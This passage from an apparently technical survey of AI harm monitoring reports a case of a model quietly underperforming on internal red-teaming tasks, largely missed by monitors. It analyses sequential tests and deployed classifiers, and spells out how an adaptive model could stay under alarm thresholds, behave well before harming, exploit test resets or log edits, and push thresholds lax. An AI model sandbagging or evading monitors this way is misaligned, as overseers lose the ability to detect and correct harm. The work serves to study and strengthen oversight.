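A bet on the wrong rate can miss persistent harm. Suppose the gambler suspects a tenfold increase, to 1,000 harmful actions a year. Each harmful action multiplies the money by 10 and each harmless one reduces it by 0.09%, so the money tends to shrink unless the model does harm more than about 391 times a year. A model that does harm 200 times a year, twice the reference rate, has at most a 9% chance of ever triggering the alarm. On average, it exceeds the reference rate by at least 91 harmful actions in the first year, and the excess grows in proportion to time. Betting on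 a doubled rate lowers the break-even point to about 144 a year, but a model that does harm 130 times a year could still go undetected.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that every test tuned to a single alternative rate has this weakness, even against a model that never adapts. The remedy is to split the initial money among many suspected rates. For a deployment of $H$ rounds, Singh uses $H$ rates $r_1, \dots, r_H$, evenly spaced between $p_0$ and 1. If $h$ of the first $t$ actions were harmful and the other $n$ were harmless, the total money is

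$$M_t = \frac{r_1^{\,h}(1-r_1)^n + \dots + r_H^{\,h}(1-r_H)^n}{H\,p_0^{\,h}(1-p_0)^n},$$

and the test stops the model when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. An average of supermartingales is a supermartingale, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

Singh's theorem limits the harm done before the test stops the model or the $H$ rounds run out. For $H \ge 8$, the number of harmful actions exceeds $p_0$ times the number of rounds played by at most

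$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\ln\frac{H}{\alpha} + \frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1.$$

For a fixed reference rate, this grows as $\sqrt{H}$ up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every sequence of actions, including those of a model that knows the rule and can always see $M_t$. The proof is arithmetic. If the alarm has not gone off, none of the $H$ bets has made much money, including the bet on the rate closest to the one observed so far, so the observed rate can't be far above $p_0$. The final 1 counts the harmful action that sets off the alarm.

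Singh also calculated the excess an optimal adversary could achieve in a small case, with a reference rate of 22.5% and 100 rounds. It was 13.7 against the mixture, below the theorem's bound of 21.6, and 35.2 against a test tuned to a rate of 88%. With 200 rounds, the excess against the mixture rose only to about 20.

### The bound and the alarm in the running example

With a million rounds, $p_0 = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the theorem allows about 35,485 harmful actions beyond the 100 expected, so the bound is useless. A direct calculation of when the alarm would go off shows that the test itself performs far better.

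| Calculation | Largest excess in a year |
|---|---|
| Singh's general bound | 35,485 |
| With an accurate term for the spacing between rates | 3,036 |
| With the exact evidence from the best single bet | 67 |
| With the money from all the bets | 60 |

Most of the gap comes from the term $(1-p_0)/(4p_0)$, which is about 2,500 here and allows for the true rate falling between two of the suspected rates. But the suspected rates are only one in a million apart, and the loss from falling between them is about 0.0025 near the rates that matter in this example.

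The rest comes from Pinsker's inequality, which the proof uses to turn evidence into a difference between rates. The inequality is reasonably accurate when the reference rate is near one half, but for rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002 it understates the evidence per round by a factor of about 1,900, because it does not account for how little a count of rare events varies by chance.

In a Poisson calculation, the standard one for counts of rare events, neither approximation is needed, and the best single bet alone raises the alarm at 167 harmful actions by the end of the year. Adding the money from the other bets lowers this threshold to 160, compared with 125 for a single test at year's end. The operator accepts a threshold 35 actions higher in exchange for being able to stop the model at any time.

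A model that reads the logs can therefore do harm 159 times in the year without being stopped. This limit is tighter than the regret bounds for the same year, and like an error-rate controller's guarantee, it applies to harm itself rather than regret.

### Slow harm and sudden harm

No test can detect a small increase quickly. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, study a game in which a model collects reward until a monitor's test ends the deployment. They use a classical lower bound: if a test has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ and is sure to detect the change eventually, it needs on average at least

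$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

rounds. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average growth per round in the logarithm of the gambler's money when the gambler bets on the true rate. In the running example, the bound gives these figures:

| Harmful actions per year | Actions before the alarm, at least | Harmful actions by then | Excess over the reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
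| 110 | 9.5 million | 1,046 | 95 |
| 150 | 426,000 | 64 | 21 |
| 200 | 119,000 | 24 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 3 | 3 |

A patient model can do more extra harm in total than a hasty one. In Harris and colleagues' game, the model's best strategy is to maximise its reward per unit of divergence, meaning per unit of evidence it reveals.

The figures in the table are for a test that is given the true rate. Singh's mixture has to cover a million possible rates, and by a rough calculation it would need about 370,000 actions to detect a doubling. By then the model would have done harm about 75 times.

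A model can also delay the alarm by behaving well first. After six months without a harmful action, the mixture's money has fallen to about two millionths of a unit. The alarm would then sound only on the 93rd harmful action in a row.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) deals with this by starting a new test in every round and adding up the money from all of them. However long the model has behaved well, some of the tests are recent and have lost little. If the operator bets on a doubled rate and sets the alarm at $10^8$ units, 14 harmful actions in a row after the quiet six months would trigger it. The guarantee is different, though, because a false alarm may be certain to come eventually. A well-behaved model is guaranteed to run for $10^8$ actions on average before one, or 100 years at the example's pace. This guarantee holds whatever makes the model change, but the paper's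 bounds on detection delay typically assume that behaviour after the change is independent of what came before, which isn't true of a model that adapts.

### A live trial

Singh tested both kinds of monitor on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. A second language model acted as the adversary and tried to cause security violations. It had access to the exact rule of the test it faced and the current value of the evidence. Each of the 48 matched runs had up to 24 tasks. The reference rate and the permitted false-alarm rate were both 5%, and Singh tuned the single-rate test to a rate of 50%.

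| | No test | Mixture | Single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 0 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Violations per run | 12.00 | 3.81 | 4.71 |
| Tasks executed per run | 24.00 | 12.21 | 16.69 |
| Violations per task executed | 50% | 31% | 28% |
| Expected violations with an optimal adversary | 12.00 | 5.62 | 5.92 |

The mixture reduced violations by 68%, but it also halved the number of tasks executed. At the original rate of one violation per two tasks, the 12.21 tasks executed would have produced about 6.1 violations. So roughly 5.9 of the 8.19 violations avoided per run are attributable to stopping early, and the other 2.3 to the adversary causing fewer violations per task. The mixture had fewer violations than the single-rate test only because it stopped sooner, since its rate of violations per task was slightly higher.

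The mixture's advantage would shrink from 0.90 violations per run to 0.30 against an optimal adversary. The language model played far from optimally against both tests, and a more capable model might do better.

Neither test raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an adversary. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because those runs contained no violations, and without a violation the gambler's money can only fall. The trial also doesn't test the theorem, which allows an excess of 12.4 violations for 24 tasks, because even the runs with no test had an excess of only 10.8.

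### Simpler ways to stop a run

Developers can apply the same idea to single runs that are going wrong. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to recognise signs of failure in a coding agent, such as a repeated action followed by an error, and to bet on them. On SWE-bench Lite, the monitor cut the agent's token use by 34% and raised the share of its outputs that were correct from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that it should have left alone.

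A simple threshold may work as well as a sequential test in some cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential tests with a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a fixed level. The threshold detected a similar share of failures and raised alarms earlier, both on mathematical reasoning and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers. Detection depended heavily on the quality of the score. Monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset with a classifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% on another dataset with a general-purpose classifier.

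Both papers assume that future runs resemble the labelled runs used for calibration. A model that adapts to the monitor breaks this assumption. Singh's test doesn't need this calibration, but it requires knowing whether each action was harmful.

### What the operator has to supply

These tests depend on accurate records of harm, because undiscovered harm counts as evidence of good behaviour. If auditors examine a random 1% of actions and nobody learns whether the rest caused harm, detecting a doubling of the harm rate takes at least 12 million actions instead of 119,000.

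Later corrections to the records also cause problems, as researchers who monitor vaccines with sequential tests have found. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example with four medical events, each of which had a one in three chance of falling in the weeks after vaccination if the vaccine was harmless. All four did, which would happen by chance only 1.2% of the time, so the test raised an alarm. If one event turns out to have the wrong date, the figure rises to 11.1%, and the alarm was unjustified. Silva and Maro propose deciding in advance how many records might be wrong and making the test stricter to allow for them. This works for clerical errors, but a model that can edit its own logs could erase more records than the test allows for.

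The reference rate also has to be right. If a well-behaved model would do harm only 50 times a year, a bad one can add another 50 harmful actions before it reaches the reference rate of 100. If the true figure is 120, a false alarm in the first year is still very unlikely, but a single test that runs for ten years would probably end the deployment. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test whether a learned safety certificate still holds for a system in use. They stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and doesn't directly predict an accident. Similarly, an alarm about a harm rate doesn't show whether the model is sabotaging its work or has received harder tasks.

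Operators will normally estimate the reference rate from past data. In vaccine monitoring, Silva and Maro recommend a version of the test that allows for uncertainty in this rate unless the historical group is at least five times as large as the group under surveillance. By that standard, a one-year test in the running example would need five years of earlier logs before operators could ignore the uncertainty. If those logs come from the same model, any harm it did in those years raises the reference rate, which may let it do more harm before the test stops it.

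The operator must also be able to stop the model and keep it stopped. If the operator restarts the test every year, a model that stays just below the alarm threshold can do 59 extra harmful actions each year, or 590 in ten years. A single ten-year test would limit the total to about 186. Resetting the test for each new version of the model creates the same problem, as does running many copies with separate tests. A thousand copies, each taking a million actions a year, could do up to 59,000 extra harmful actions a year, while one pooled test would allow about 1,900. With a pooled test, however, one false alarm would shut down every copy.

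Finally, the harm done before the alarm has to be tolerable. The test can count attempts that the monitor blocked, so some of its evidence comes from actions that did no damage. If the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, about 32 of the 160 that lead to an alarm will get through, compared with 20 in an ordinary year. A model that concentrates on actions the monitor misses would get more of them through. For irreversible harm, Singh concludes that detecting it afterwards can't replace a trusted constraint on the action.

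## How deployed monitors compare with the assumptions

In online learning theory, a monitor learns during deployment and can change its threshold after every round. The monitors that AI developers describe in most detail are classifiers trained on labelled examples before deployment. Developers choose a threshold, then leave it and the classifier unchanged until a new version is ready.

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

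Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that scores each user prompt together with Claude's response while Claude is still writing it.

The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, and an alarm stops the rest of the response.

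Anthropic tried this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a monitor scores traffic without affecting it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. For a million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The number of refusals is half the number of alarms that the good threshold raises in the running example.

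The 0.05% is a refusal rate, so it includes any correct refusals. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms. The paper doesn't report what share of queries were harmful, or how many harmful queries got through on live traffic. A shadow run also can't show how people would rephrase their requests after a refusal, which is Ray's objection to error rates measured without blocking.

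Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the classifiers. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 random conversations with Free and Pro users of Claude.ai, an increase of about 19 conversations. One conversation can contain many queries, so the two rates are hard to compare. In the newer paper, a system of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and a two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036%. Much of the apparent drop from 0.38% to 0.05% may therefore come from different units and thresholds.

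The evidence on missed harm comes from people paid to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is suggestive but not strong.

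### Google's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by scoring only the user's input. The research informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini products, but the error rates below come from test sets. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless questions that resemble them. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to do the same job and that costs far more to run.

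| Test set | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% is high when harm is rare. With these error rates, the probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms a year in the running example. If the harmful actions resembled the short attacks, it would miss about 9 of the 100, and the total loss would be about 80 units, compared with 100 for a monitor that never raises an alarm and 30 for the good threshold. If they resembled the rewritten attacks, the loss would be about 113 units, and the operator would do better without the probe.

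This partly reflects how the researchers chose the threshold. They minimised a weighted error on validation data, counting one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as much as ten percentage points of misses. In the running example, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 alarms, or 100 units, and one percentage point of misses is a single harmful action, or 1 unit, so the ratio should be 100 to 1. If each alarm and each miss counted as much as in the example, Google's 10-to-1 weights would suit a deployment with about ten times as many harmful actions.

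The researchers also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. Passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Monitors for a developer's own agents

Besides monitoring for customer misuse, developers monitor the AI agents that work inside their own companies, where the model itself may be the adversary.

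In March 2026, OpenAI was using its model GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its coding agents, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It read each agent's tool use and internal reasoning after a session ended, then sent suspicious cases to human reviewers, with more severe cases going to them within 30 minutes. An alarm after the session can't stop the action that caused it, so this arrangement is more like a sequential test than a threshold that blocks actions.

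By late October, OpenAI had a system with more layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. If the auditors choose some actions at random, these audits can provide the missing labels for allowed actions.

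A case from November shows why those labels matter. OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A deliberately poor result can look just like an honest failure. OpenAI did discover the behaviour, so this kind of harm can sometimes be observed, but the monitors' alarms alone would have greatly understated it.

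Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of the company's monitors in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Written reasoning may become less informative to monitors. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also reveals less than before. A monitor that relies on written reasoning could get steadily worse without any increase in regret, because regret compares its threshold only with other thresholds on the same score, and those would get worse too.

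### Good rankings and usable alarms

Researchers often summarise a monitor's quality by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether monitors with a high AUROC also work as alarms.

Gao used four tasks and set each threshold on separate data, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% or 10%. These are the results for the monitor with the highest AUROC in each task:

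| What the monitor had to predict | AUROC | Detected with a 5% limit | Detected with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the stakes in a prompt are high | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in its data | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

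In the third task, the monitor ranked individual attempts well but caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, but the alarm threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If those score above most of the harmful cases, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms also misses those harmful cases.

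The false alarm rate also depends on the unit of counting. Gao counted false alarms in the third task by case, with ten attempts in each. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a case has a 40% chance of at least one. The good threshold in the running example raises a false alarm on only 0.092% of harmless actions, but by the same calculation it would interrupt about 4.5% of harmless 50-action sessions.

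The fourth task had too little data to set a threshold. To be 95% confident that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, an operator needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that none of them falls in the top share $\alpha$ of harmless scores, and then even a threshold at the highest observed score would be too low. A 5% limit requires 59 cases and a 10% limit requires 29, but Gao had only 23. For a limit of 0.1%, closer to what the running example needs, the number is 2,995. A company with millions of users can collect that many easily if it can establish that they are harmless.

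Even a properly set threshold may not carry over to new tasks. In the test with hidden instructions, two other monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that if the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the probability of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been below 0.2%. A different set of tasks was enough to break the calibration, even though nobody had adapted to these monitors.

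Probes helped in Gao's first two tasks. With the 5% limit on false alarms, adding activations to a monitor that used only visible information raised detection from 38% to 64% in the first task and from 61% to 72% in the second. The third test was also small, with two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set. But a 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for the running example, because it would produce about 50,000 false alarms a year and a loss of 500 units, five times the loss from having no monitor.

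Operators should therefore compare monitors at the false-alarm rate they intend to use. In one exploratory experiment, Gao trained a monitor for false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81% of cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. Similar training for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

### The assumptions one by one

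The table sets the public facts about three of these systems against what the theorems require.

| Question | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Gemini probes | OpenAI's internal monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an online rule update the monitor? | None described; weights are fixed | Threshold fixed on validation data | Unknown |
| Does anyone observe the loss on allowed actions? | No labels reported for live traffic | Labels for test sets; unknown for live traffic | Audits of internal traffic; share unknown |
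| Are decisions random? | No random element described | Fixed threshold in tests; unknown in products | Unknown |
| How many rounds pass before replacement? | Undisclosed | Unknown | New design after about seven months; number of actions unknown |
| What is the false-alarm rate? | At most 0.05% of queries in the shadow run | 0.7% on ordinary short prompts in tests | Unknown |
| How common is harm? | Undisclosed | Very rare; no figure | Unknown |

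Outside evaluators may eventually fill some of these gaps. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from the developers' own models, are now the main way these companies oversee their internal agents. They propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, for example that its monitors cover every internal deployment and would detect a rogue deployment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measurements of how well companies oversee their agents, and announces plans to admit evaluators from several organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

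The missing update rule is the most basic difference. Hedge's guarantee comes from how it changes its weights, so it doesn't cover a fixed threshold. A developer who releases a new monitor every six months could be treated as a very slow online learner, but if Hedge could change its threshold only twice a year in the running example, its regret bound would be about 760,000 units.

Developers could add an update rule for false alarms using only the labels they get from reviewing flagged actions, because an allowed action can't be a false alarm. An error-rate controller could relax the threshold after each false alarm and tighten it otherwise. The laxest threshold never raises an alarm, so by the usual arithmetic false alarms would stay near a chosen limit whatever the model did. This would correct the kind of drift Gao found, but a hostile model could push the threshold towards its laxest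 setting by issuing many harmless actions that look suspicious.

Measuring missed harm requires labels for allowed actions, and a cascade can provide some of them with little extra compute. If Anthropic's system sent the second classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe allows, the second classifier's workload would rise by about 17%, and its verdicts would give an estimate of how much harm the probe misses. The second classifier also makes mistakes, but human auditors could check a sample of its verdicts.

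Randomness would also help against users who search for gaps in the monitor by trial and error. Kramár and colleagues consider randomising between thresholds in a cascade, but their aim is to balance cost against accuracy. Error-rate controllers and Singh's sequential test don't need secret randomness, so missing labels matter more for them than predictability does.

More traffic does not speed up guaranteed convergence when each label takes a fixed time to arrive. In the running example, Hedge's worst-case regret per round takes 115 million rounds to fall below the rate of harmful actions. With immediate labels, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would get there in just over a day. If every label takes 30 minutes, more traffic brings more rounds per day but also more rounds before each label arrives, and the two effects cancel. The time required is then about 115 million times 30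 minutes, or 6,600 years. The sharper bound for rare harm reduces this to about ten years, still far longer than the roughly seven months between OpenAI's two monitoring designs.
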